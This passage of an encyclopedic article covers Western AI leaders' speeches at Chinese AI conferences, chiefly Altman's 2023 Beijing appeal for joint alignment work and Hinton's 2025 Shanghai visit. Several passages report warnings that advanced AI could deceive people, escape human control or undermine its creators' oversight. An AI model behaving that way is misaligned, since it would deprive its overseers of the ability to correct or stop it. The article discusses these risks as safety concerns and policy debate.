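# Western AI leaders and researchers speaking at Chinese AI conferences

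## The Beijing and Shanghai conferences and who speaks at them

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) conference and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai are China's two best-known annual gatherings on artificial intelligence (AI). WAIC began in 2018 and the BAAI conference in 2019. Scientists, company heads and officials speak at both, including guests from North America and Europe. Sam Altman, chief executive of the American company OpenAI, addressed the Beijing conference by video in June 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, spoke in Shanghai in July 2025. Both discussed the dangers of advanced AI and asked for cooperation with China in dealing with them.

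### A research meeting in Beijing

BAAI is a non-profit research institute that receives money and data from the state. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government set it up in November 2018 with support from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018) reports that the science minister and Chen Jining, then mayor of Beijing, attended the founding ceremony.

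The institute opened its first conference on 31 October 2019. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports that the organisers called it an AI gathering for insiders and wanted it to become Beijing's academic calling card. About 1,500 researchers came, and the nine specialist forums covered topics from the mathematical foundations of AI to its ethics, safety and governance. At the opening, Li Meng, a deputy science minister, said that strong AI (a machine with general, human-like intelligence) was still remote. He warned against mythologising the technology by expecting strong AI soon and growing afraid of it. Several Western guests at later conferences asked the audience to take that kind of fear seriously.

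Officials have continued to attend the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) conference. A deputy science minister and a deputy mayor spoke at the opening in 2023, according to PolicyCN's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, and researchers from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic took part that year. Yin Yong, who welcomed the first conference as deputy mayor, opened the 2025 one as mayor, according to the Beijing government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). The programme is still aimed at researchers, and in June 2026 it had 25 seminars and about 200 talks and dialogues over two days, on subjects such as AI agents and "world models", which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave.

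### A state fair in Shanghai

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, traces WAIC to two government plans. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai's officials wrote their own version within months. The city's planners for 2019–2021 listed WAIC among the platforms with which Shanghai would gather innovation resources from around the world. President Xi Jinping sent a letter to the first conference, in September 2018, saying that AI was an opportunity, that it raised new questions of law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries should explore them together.

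Almost all the hosts of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai are official bodies. According to Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), the 2026 hosts were six central ministries and commissions (including the Foreign Ministry), the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national science association and the Shanghai city government. Companies exhibit and launch products there. The public can buy tickets, which officially cost 168 yuan (about 25 US dollars) in 2026. Cao (2026), in *Heat, hardware and high stakes*, met parents there who wanted to show their children the future and graduates looking for work. DigiChina put attendance at the first WAIC at more than 170,000.

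The conference later gained a diplomatic programme, and in 2024 the organisers renamed it the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance (China Daily, 2025). Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks that year. Chen Jining, by then Shanghai's Communist Party leader, announced a "Shanghai Declaration" on governing AI, according to Concordia AI (2024), a Chinese AI safety organisation. At WAIC in 2025, the Chinese government released a 13-point action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in July 2026. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the 2026 High-Level Meeting, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

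Western scientists speak mostly to other researchers in Beijing, while their audience in Shanghai also includes delegations, exhibitors and paying visitors. The difference narrowed a little in July 2026, when WAIC, the Shanghai conference, added an academic conference chaired by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It accepted 57 of 282 submissions, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026).

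### The forms an appearance can take

The most visible way to take part is to give a keynote in person. The speaker travels to China, poses for the official photographs and may share a stage with politicians. Whitfield Diffie, an American pioneer of modern cryptography, did this in Beijing in June 2026. After his talk, Li Chaozhuo, a security researcher at the host organization, BAAI, interviewed him in public (Liu, 2026, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*).

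Speaking by video is much easier than making the trip. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, began his 2023 Beijing talk by apologising for his absence and saying he had not been to China for a very long time, according to PingWest's transcript. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) reports that Altman appeared the same weekend on a large screen in a packed auditorium and took questions afterwards. Remote speakers avoid the politics of the trip but miss any chance to talk privately with officials or laboratory heads at the venue.

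In a panel or staged dialogue, a Western guest has to respond to a Chinese counterpart in public. Elon Musk debated Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, at WAIC in 2019, and the 2023 programme in Beijing paired Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, with Andrew Yao. Side forums are smaller meetings within the main conference, and outside organisations can run them. Concordia AI, for example, held a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC in July 2024, with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. Such forums give safety specialists more time and a better-informed audience than the main stage, but fewer cameras. Closed meetings are not streamed, so participants can speak freely, but outsiders learn only what the participants choose to publish.

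The form of a talk determines how much others can check. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) preserves a Chinese news outlet's announcement that it would stream the 2023 alignment forum on its own app, Weibo and WeChat. Most people, though, know a speech through someone's summary or translation, which can introduce mistakes. Synced's English account of Altman's talk has him calling for "API safety" (an API is the interface through which one program uses another), but his subject was AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Synced also printed a garbled remark about China's "best AI systems". In Global Times (2023), Altman praised Chinese talent and said that solving alignment "requires the best minds from around the world". Synced's errors look like faulty transcription, and nothing suggests censorship. But a reader who had only its summary would have missed Altman's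 reason for wanting Chinese researchers involved.

Xinhua, the state news agency, also chooses which of a speaker's remarks most Chinese readers will see. Thome notes that it quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at WAIC 2025 on the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models. This one quotation is not enough to show that Xinhua left out less welcome remarks.

### Who has spoken

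The table below lists Western guests whom a programme or press report ties to a particular year. A dash means that no name met that condition, though Western guests may well have spoken that year. The pandemic pushed the 2020 Beijing conference online. Judea Pearl and Joseph Sifakis were among five winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, who took part, according to Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*. The 2022 names are of people due to speak, because they come from an advance notice, Beijing government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022). For Shanghai, the city government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) covers the 2025 science session, and *WAIC Highlights Part Two* by Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) describes the 2026 main forum.

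| Year | BAAI conference, Beijing | WAIC, Shanghai | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First held in 2019 | — | |
| 2019 | Christopher Manning, Stanford University (in person) | Elon Musk, Tesla (in person) | Huanqiu; Thome |
| 2020 | Judea Pearl, University of California, Los Angeles; Joseph Sifakis, Verimag laboratory, Grenoble (both online) | — | Meituan Technology Team |
| 2021 | — | — | |
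| 2022 | Cynthia Dwork, Harvard University; Adi Shamir, Weizmann Institute (announced; form not reported) | — | Beijing government |
| 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, Meta (both by video); Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto, Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley, Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute, and David Holz, Midjourney (form not reported) | — | Synced; Global Times; PingWest |
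| 2024 | — | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal (side forum; form not reported) | Concordia AI |
| 2025 | Yoshua Bengio; Richard Sutton, University of Alberta (form not reported) | Geoffrey Hinton and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google (both in person); Richard Sutton (form not reported) | Beijing government; Shanghai government; Thome |
| 2026 | Whitfield Diffie, formerly Sun Microsystems (in person); Andrew Barto, University of Massachusetts Amherst (video) | Richard Sutton; Yoshua Bengio; Gilles Brassard, University of Montreal; Omar Yaghi, University of California, Berkeley (form not reported) | Liu; Li and colleagues |

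"Form not reported" appears repeatedly because Chinese reports often say that a guest gave a keynote without saying where the guest was. A name on the programme is therefore weak evidence of a visit. Thome also lists former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger among WAIC's speakers between 2019 and 2025, without giving the year, and describes Musk as a high-level participant until 2025, without giving details of his later appearances.

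Professors outnumber executives. Among the company heads in the table, only Altman was leading a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable general AI models of its time) when he spoke. In its June 2026 press release, carried by Barchart (2026), BAAI counted 14 Turing Award winners among its guests to date and then singled out Altman.

### Speeches, Track II and diplomacy

Conference speakers represent only themselves, and they do not have to agree on a text or report back later. Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries, can return to the same questions and build on earlier statements. The closest example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the second dialogue in Beijing in March 2024, with BAAI as partner. Hinton, Bengio and Yao joined a call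 there for "red lines", limits that AI developers should not cross, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The group had already met near Oxford and later met in Venice. Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the statements from all three meetings.

Official diplomacy involves people who can commit a government. The 29 states that signed the WAICO agreement took on obligations, however light, which scientists could not have done on their behalf. WAIC blurs this distinction by holding diplomacy and scientists' talks at the same event. In July 2026 Bengio, a university professor, presented the United Nations framework for AI governance at the main forum, with Chinese ministries as hosts. The presence of ministers may help a speaker's warning spread, but it does not make the warning a negotiating position. Applause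 or a seat near the premier is not evidence that anyone in authority acted on it.

### Alignment, loss of control and anquan

Three terms recur in the Western guests' remarks. *Alignment* is the research problem of making an AI system reliably pursue its makers' intended aims. This technical work is done inside laboratories. Altman's example in 2023 was "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems whose output is too difficult or plentiful for people to check unaided.

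*Loss of control* is the risk that people can no longer control, correct or stop AI systems. Failed alignment is one way this could happen, and the stakes rise as systems become more capable. In his closing talk at the 2023 Beijing conference, Hinton said he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one. He also feared that very capable systems would become expert at deceiving people and could then get people to act for them.

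The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and in official usage it often refers to public order and control of information. English translations vary as a result. Synced calls the forum that Altman opened in 2023 the "AI Safety and Alignment" forum, while Longport calls it the "AI Security and Alignment" forum. DigiChina used both words when describing BAAI's centre for AI ethics, writing of "safety or security principles". A Western scientist who calls for cooperation on AI safety may be thinking of systems that escape human control, and a Chinese official can agree while thinking of illegal content or cyberattacks, so using the same word is poor evidence that speakers share a concern.

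### Four views of the appearances

Altman's case for speaking in China is that alignment is hard and many of the people who could help solve it are Chinese, so they and Western researchers should work on it together. Hinton argues that governments that compete over everything else would all lose if AI took control, so they can share methods for preventing it. The Chinese hosts' aims include attracting talent, raising Beijing's and Shanghai's standing, and gathering support for China's approach to governing AI. Critics object that Western guests give prestige to a state programme, and perhaps technical help to a rival, and get little in return.

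These views differ on whether the warnings reached decision-makers in China and whether the contact lasted after the conference. Altman's and Hinton's arguments depend on both being true, at least to some degree. If neither is true, the critics are largely right about the benefits, whatever one thinks of the costs. The hosts can gain much of what they want either way, because having a famous guest on stage serves their purposes immediately.

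## Sam Altman's 2023 Beijing speech and the case for solving alignment together

Sam Altman opened a day-long forum on AI safety and alignment at the BAAI conference on the morning of 10 June 2023, speaking by video link to a hall in Zhongguancun, a technology district in western Beijing. The programme, preserved by Longport, billed it as his first speech to a Chinese audience. The launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT the year before had set off a rush into AI in China, although OpenAI did not offer the product there.

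The speech was one stop on a tour of more than 20 countries, on which Altman urged governments to regulate the most powerful AI systems. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (Kahn, 2023) reported that he drew both protesters and people wanting selfies in London in late May. He also clashed with European regulators while there by saying that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed laws holding companies accountable for how people use their systems. On 9 June he was in Seoul to meet President Yoon Suk Yeol. According to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*, he said there that very powerful systems have a global impact and therefore require global cooperation. The next morning he made the same case to Chinese researchers.

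### What Altman asked for

Altman forecast that within ten years AGI systems may exceed human expertise in nearly every field and could eventually outproduce some of the largest companies, Global Times reported. He expected them to create shared wealth and raise living standards if countries managed the risks together. In May he had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the Beijing audience that current AI problems were serious but that he was confident people would solve them, and his proposals concerned future systems.

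Altman proposed that countries write common norms and standards for AGI through an inclusive process, so that the same guidelines apply everywhere. He also proposed that they cooperate to build trust that others are developing powerful systems safely, in a way that outsiders can verify. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. He said he did not expect this to be easy.

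Verification is the hardest part of that plan. IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, which is scarce and leaves physical traces. A data centre looks much the same from outside whatever model a company is training in it, and anyone who has the finished model's file can copy it. To check a promise about training, an inspector would need access to computers that companies and governments guard closely, and the researchers in the hall could not grant it. According to Synced, Altman wanted the scientific and technical community to start with a smaller step, by finding ways to share advances in AGI safety while respecting intellectual property rights. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane has since suggested a body similar to the IAEA with China as a member, The Edge Singapore reported.

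Altman gave OpenAI's research as an example of what people could share. He said that its alignment work had brought the answers of GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model, closer to human values. He also proposed exploring scalable oversight.

Altman said that great powers had their differences but had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times. He said China had "some of the best AI talent in the world", so he wanted its researchers to help with alignment and hoped they would make great contributions. He also quoted the Chinese proverb that a journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step.

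### Questions from the audience

Altman then took questions. He said OpenAI would try to build a GPT-5 at some point, though not soon, and that he hoped the company could return to robotics, which it had worked on in its early days. He also said that making AI safe requires understanding what users in different countries want, and that developers need much more input on this.

The question with most at stake for his hosts was about open source. In the AI industry, this usually means releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Accounts of Altman's answer differ slightly. Global Times reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to open more models, while Zheng wrote in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, a Bloomberg report, that the company planned to do so as part of its efforts to make AI safe. In both accounts,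 he named no model or date.

BAAI had taken a clearer position that weekend. After the opening ceremony, its director, Huang Tiejun, had released the WuDao 3.0 family of language and image models as open source and said that no one institution or company should monopolise large models. Openness may help safety. Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, said in a discussion published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that open models are easier for outsiders to verify and review. But a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Altman's answer did not commit OpenAI to either view. Almost two years later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning an open-weight model, partly in response to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly.

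### The other speakers and their disagreement about the danger

More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in the 2023 conference, some of them online, according to PolicyCN. Western companies with researchers there included Meta, DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Midjourney and Stability AI. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, also lists Nvidia and counts about a dozen notable participants from the United States and Britain. Chinese speakers came from leading universities, Baidu, and two companies under American sanctions, Huawei and iFlytek. The United States sanctioned iFlytek in 2019 for helping the Chinese government watch Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, according to TechHQ.

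Much of the programme was technical. The developers of language models such as T5 and RoBERTa explained their results, and Arieh Warshel, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, described how AI could help study catalysis. David Holz of the image-generation company Midjourney speculated that laboratories might one day combine specialised systems, one contributing vision and another language, much as a brain combines its senses. PolicyCN still considered risk and ethics a particular focus that year, and the Saturday forum covered them for a full day. The forum's programme also listed Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the writer Brian Christian, Zhang Hongjiang, and Xie Minxi, founder of Concordia AI.

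LeCun and Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award, disagreed most sharply. LeCun told the conference that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence. He argued that current language models learn only from text, so they miss most of what people know about the physical world. They also take a fixed number of computing steps between question and answer, which leaves them unable to reason or plan as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, he said, and no AI system could do the same. He proposed a different design, in which a system learns a model of the world by observation and then plans its actions to minimise a "cost", a number that measures how far an outcome is from its goal. He said that because people would choose the cost function, they could make sure such machines were helpful and had no wish to dominate.

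Hinton, who closed the forum that afternoon, thought superintelligence might come much sooner than he had once believed. His talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", shared its title with a lecture he had given in Cambridge on 25 May, which CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) describes. The first path is digital computation, which uses a great deal of energy but allows exactly the same computation to run on different machines, so what a model has learned can outlast any one of them. The second is mortal computation, in which a system learns to exploit the quirks of one particular piece of low-power hardware, and what it knows dies with that hardware. Hinton had worked on mortal computation to save energy, using a learning algorithm called Forward-Forward that had done well on small image collections. He ended by warning that bad actors would use intelligent machines to manipulate voters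 and win wars, and that the machines might take control themselves. The one small advantage he saw was that people, rather than evolution, had built these systems, so they might lack the aggressive drives of our ancestors. He asked the young researchers in the audience to work out the rest.

LeCun and Hinton disagreed about control as well as timing, and LeCun's case on control was weaker than he made it sound. His reassurance depends on someone writing the right cost function, but writing an objective that makes a powerful system do what its makers intend, even in situations they never imagined, is the alignment problem itself. He also said that no one had yet built the kind of system he was describing. If he was right that such systems were far off, researchers had more time than Hinton feared, but they still had to solve the problem.

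Russell agreed with part of each position. Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) summarises his public dialogue with Andrew Yao, in which he said that AGI did not yet exist, that large language models were one piece of a puzzle whose final picture no one knew, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not understand the world. He was still worried. Engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, he said, but no one can explain how the inside of a language model gives it the properties it has. His most immediate worry was the race between technology companies, which had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. He said humans could lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

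Yao was more concerned with the people who own the machines. They might want to change other people's behaviour, he said, and could hide that intention inside a complicated program. He wanted agreement on how to govern AI before anyone built AGI or an arms race began.

Two other guests spoke about how to inspect AI systems. Tegmark recommended mechanistic interpretability, which means studying the inside of a trained neural network to find out how it computes its answers. A neuroscientist can record from only a few neurons in a living brain, but a researcher can measure every neuron and connection in an artificial network and alter them freely. He hoped this work would eventually lead to AI systems that are guaranteed to be trustworthy. Sifakis was less optimistic. He called a system explainable only if its behaviour can be described by a mathematical model or another model that people can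 understand, and many AI systems fail that test.

### Testing Altman's argument

Altman's case for joint work is that alignment is a difficult, unsolved problem, a failure would do harm across borders, and many of the people who could work on it are in China, so Western laboratories should publicly ask them to help.

Few speakers in Beijing would have disputed that alignment was unsolved. Hinton said he could not see how to prevent a superintelligent system from manipulating people, and Russell made a similar point with his comparison to aeroplanes. OpenAI's plans were consistent with this view. In July it announced a team to align systems much smarter than people and promised the work a fifth of its computing power. Altman's examples also support this view. GPT-4's better behaviour shows that current methods work when people can judge whether an answer is good. Scalable oversight is meant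 for when they cannot, and in June 2023 it was still a research idea.

The premise about borders is true of only some harms. Borders would not contain an AI system that escaped human control, because it would be software on a connected network, but a biased or offensive chatbot is mostly a matter for national regulators. Knight (2023) reported in a Wired newsletter five days after the speech that many AI experts thought the attention to extinction was misplaced and considered bias and misinformation more pressing. For anyone who holds that view, the reason for involving China is much weaker.

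Harm that crosses borders is a reason to cooperate that does not depend on Chinese talent. If a badly aligned system built anywhere could endanger everyone, then every laboratory able to build one needs good safety methods, including laboratories that did not help invent them. Altman gave a different reason when he praised China's researchers, which was that more good minds would solve the problem sooner. OpenAI would need to learn what Chinese researchers were finding to benefit from their work, and to share what it knew with Chinese laboratories to protect against failures there. Altman's plea for knowledge sharing covers both, but his most quoted sentence covers only the benefit of Chinese talent.

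Spreading alignment methods was less urgent in 2023 than it might seem. The Wall Street Journal put China one to two years behind the United States in generative AI, so the systems closest to being dangerous were American. But the gap was also a reason to start cooperating early, because researchers find that easier before their laboratories are close rivals. Yao made much the same point.

There was good evidence of Chinese talent in AI generally. A Brookings Institution paper cited by the Journal found that China produced more high-quality AI research papers than the United States, though it trailed in breakthroughs that change the field. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had named BAAI among the three leaders in AI innovation, according to Zheng. Neither fact is about alignment, but the forum's programme did include safety research on Chinese language models, and several Chinese scientists,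 including BAAI's director, had signed the open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. However, Zhang Hongjiang told Knight that BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks, and said alignment would "definitely" get more effort. Altman's premise about Chinese talent was therefore about potential. That may be enough for his purpose, because a strong machine-learning researcher can move into alignment without starting from scratch, but in June 2023 no one could point to much Chinese alignment work that OpenAI was missing.

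Unlike a private meeting, Altman's speech could reach many researchers at once, and an appeal from the head of the world's best-known AI company could make alignment more attractive to students in Beijing. But his request would have been more convincing with an offer of joint projects, staff exchanges or access to OpenAI's models for Chinese researchers, and the accounts of the speech mention none of these. Altman was asking them to help align systems that they could not officially use, though some people in China had found ways around the block.

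### Alignment and better products

A serious objection to Altman's plan is that much alignment research also makes AI more useful. After its initial training, a language model only continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. OpenAI turned such a model into ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on the technique as a way of making AI do what people want, but it also made the chatbot worth paying for. A Chinese company that learned to do this better would have a model that was safer and also competed better with OpenAI's.

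OpenAI accepted the general point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which says that progress in safety and progress in capabilities often have to come together, and that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The company hoped only that safety would gain ground relative to capabilities. Both examples in Altman's speech involve safety and capabilities together. GPT-4's better answers helped OpenAI sell it. Scalable oversight would let a laboratory train models on tasks too difficult for its staff to grade, which would make the models more capable as well as easier to supervise.

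The objection does not defeat the case for sharing, because it applies to some safety knowledge more than other safety knowledge. A test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or an account of how a system deceived its operators, helps another laboratory know what to look out for and adds little to its product. Hinton argued in Shanghai in 2025 that countries can share ways of keeping AI benign without sharing ways of making it more intelligent. The limit Altman proposed, respect for intellectual property, is a poor way to separate safety knowledge from knowledge that makes AI more capable, because it protects trade secrets of either kind. A company could withhold a safety technique because it was commercially valuable, and publish a training method that helped its foreign rivals because it no longer needed to keep the method secret.

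Yao's remark about the owners of machines raises another difficulty. A well-aligned model does what its makers intend, and Chinese law restricts what makers in China can have it do. The draft rules that China published in April 2023 would have banned AI from producing "politically sensitive" speech, according to TechHQ. When Beijing issued its final rules for generative AI in July, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saw a hopeful sign that China and the United States might one day coordinate, since both were now regulating the technology. But the final rules also listed inciting subversion as illegal content. Better alignment methods would help a Chinese company build a model that refuses to help terrorists, and also one that refuses to discuss banned subjects. Altman's answer about learning what users in each country want did not address this problem, because a government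 may not allow what users want. The argument for joint work is therefore strongest for the narrow aim of keeping AI systems from escaping all human control, which censors and civil libertarians can both support.

### What Chinese officials, researchers and journalists made of it

The day before, the science ministry's vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session that ChatGPT had brought general AI closer and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected it to change the division of labour, create new business models and alter the world economy, in which countries with an advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might lead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, translated a Chinese newspaper's account of the speech as *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*. In that account, Wu said new forms of intelligence, including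 superintelligence, would become both more valuable and more disruptive. He ended by asking all parties to strengthen "international cooperation and open sharing".

Those words resemble Altman's, but Wu wanted sharing for AI's healthy development, while Altman wanted it for safety. The newspaper account contains nothing about alignment or machines escaping control, though it gives only highlights, so Wu may have said more. Still, the minister's main message to that audience was about growth.

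Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, covered Altman at length on the day. It reported his praise of Chinese talent, his forecast for the coming decade, and his remarks about the extinction statement, the IAEA and great powers. Wang Peng, a Beijing researcher, told the paper that people in China fully understood the urgency of regulating AI, but that international rules would be hard to agree on while some Americans exaggerated a threat from China. Wang also condemned "small courtyards and high walls", the Chinese phrase for American limits on technology exports. In the article, Altman's call for cooperation became an argument against those limits, though no account mentions him raising them.

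Global Times went further on Sunday. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) named American "decoupling" as an obstacle and quoted a Chinese researcher at the event who took the gathering as proof that science "knows no boundaries". It gave a good deal of space to Tegmark, who had said that China was uniquely placed to lead research and help set the world's agenda for AI regulation. He had also welcomed "Chinese wisdom and leadership", which was more generous praise than anything Altman offered. The report repeated Altman's appeal for global trust but replaced his words about verification and its difficulty with an ellipsis. The cut may have been for length, since Saturday's report had printed those words, but it removed the only demand in the passage that would have required China to let others check its work.

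The business press drew on Bloomberg. Caixin's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) carried Zheng's story the same day. Two days later, in *OpenAI CEO*, Li wrote for the chip-industry outlet JW Insights that the speech had drawn wide attention in China's technology sector, and repeated the lines about talent and global cooperation. Li cut the end of Zheng's sentence, which mentioned Xi Jinping's call for more state oversight of AI on national security grounds, and left out that ChatGPT was unavailable in China.

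Zhang Hongjiang, who had helped to organise the event, was the most appreciative. He told Knight that Altman was doing humankind a service by touring the world and talking to governments. He also said researchers in China were deeply concerned about the new abilities appearing in AI systems. As chairman of the host institute, speaking to an American magazine, he had reason to praise his guest. But he mentioned that Chinese scientists had signed the pause letter, and they had done so before the speech, so some people in the hall already shared Altman's worry.

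### What Americans made of it

American reports contrasted the speech with Washington's policy. The United States had restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train AI since October 2022, and TechHQ observed that Altman was choosing engagement while his government tried to slow China down. The paper noted that the audience had cheered the maker of a product they could not officially buy. *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, concluded that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation on AI.

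Others suspected his motives. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation called the appeal "possibly the most hazardous" part of Altman's campaign for regulation, given the US-China rivalry, and presumed that he wanted rules that would help OpenAI's business. His clash with the European Union gives that suspicion some support, since he had asked for global rules while objecting to EU rules that were close to becoming law. Even if he did want rules that helped OpenAI, his argument about alignment could still be right.

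The most hostile reading was political. HotAir's *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023), published on a conservative American site, quoted his phrase "transparency and knowledge-sharing" and claimed he had made clear he meant sharing with the Chinese Communist Party. Altman's quoted words are about researchers, and he set intellectual property rights as a limit. The article did have a point about the setting, however. A state-backed institute hosted the conference, a vice minister opened it, and common standards verified in the manner of the IAEA would require an agreement with the Chinese government, which the Party runs. Altman's language later changed, and by July 2024 he was urging the United States and its allies to keep "democratic AI" ahead of "authoritarian AI", as Fortune (2024) reported.

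HotAir and JW Insights both relied on a sentence from the opening of Zheng's story, that China should play a "key role" in shaping the guardrails for AI. The sentence is Zheng's summary and has no quotation marks. Li presented it as Altman's own statement, which made it an endorsement of China's standing, and HotAir used it as evidence that he wanted to work with the Party. The words reporters quoted are more modest. Altman thought China had excellent researchers and hoped they would contribute.

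## Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 Shanghai speech and the case for sharing safety methods

When Altman asked Chinese researchers to help with alignment, he did not say which safety knowledge rival countries could share without also helping each other build stronger AI. Geoffrey Hinton proposed an answer in Shanghai two years later. He argued that the methods for teaching an AI system not to want control over people are at least somewhat different from the methods for making it smarter, so governments could share the safety methods and keep the rest to themselves.

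Hinton made this case in person, on what Concordia AI's *Special Edition* took to be his first visit to China. According to Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), Hinton, then 77, stood throughout his keynote because a long-standing back problem made it almost impossible for him to sit. NetEase's *WAIC 2025*, a commentary on the conference, attributed the trip to his growing alarm about the need to govern AI.

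### The days before the conference

Hinton first attended the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), part of the Track II series that had produced the Beijing red lines in 2024. The Safe AI Forum held it in Shanghai on 22–25 July with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, signed its statement, the Shanghai Consensus. Bengio took part remotely and also signed, according to Gu's *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025). The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, which earlier statements in the series had treated mostly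 as a future risk. They wanted developers to be required to evaluate and monitor advanced models before and after release, and countries to agree on limits that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design. Participants then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

On 24 July, while the dialogue was still under way, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. Chen is also on the Communist Party's Politburo, whose 24 members are China's most senior officials. Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, also attended. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen described AI as a strategic priority for the city and hoped for rules that would steer it in a beneficial, safe and equitable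 direction, while Hinton and the other guests praised Shanghai's progress in innovation and governance. Concordia AI quotes official wording in which the guests added that countries must balance progress with safety.

Neither version attributes a warning to Hinton alone. He was more specific during the conference, when he told Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, that AI carried several safety risks, had to remain under human control and was a promising subject for cooperation. Concordia AI thought he had probably raised dangers such as loss of control with both men, but the official accounts do not identify the risks they discussed.

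### From digital minds to a tiger cub

Hinton gave his keynote on 26 July, after Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. He had already used its title, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", for a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2023 and for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture on 2 June 2025. Much of the argument was therefore one he had already made in America and Britain.

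Hinton started with the history of AI, which he presented as a contest between two traditions, according to *WAIC2025*, a report for a Chinese electronics-industry newspaper (Song and Chen, 2025). In his account, the logical tradition dominated for most of the past century. Its followers thought intelligence was reasoning, and that a machine could reason by applying rules to symbols. Followers of the biological tradition, including Alan Turing and John von Neumann, thought intelligence began with learning in a network of neurons.

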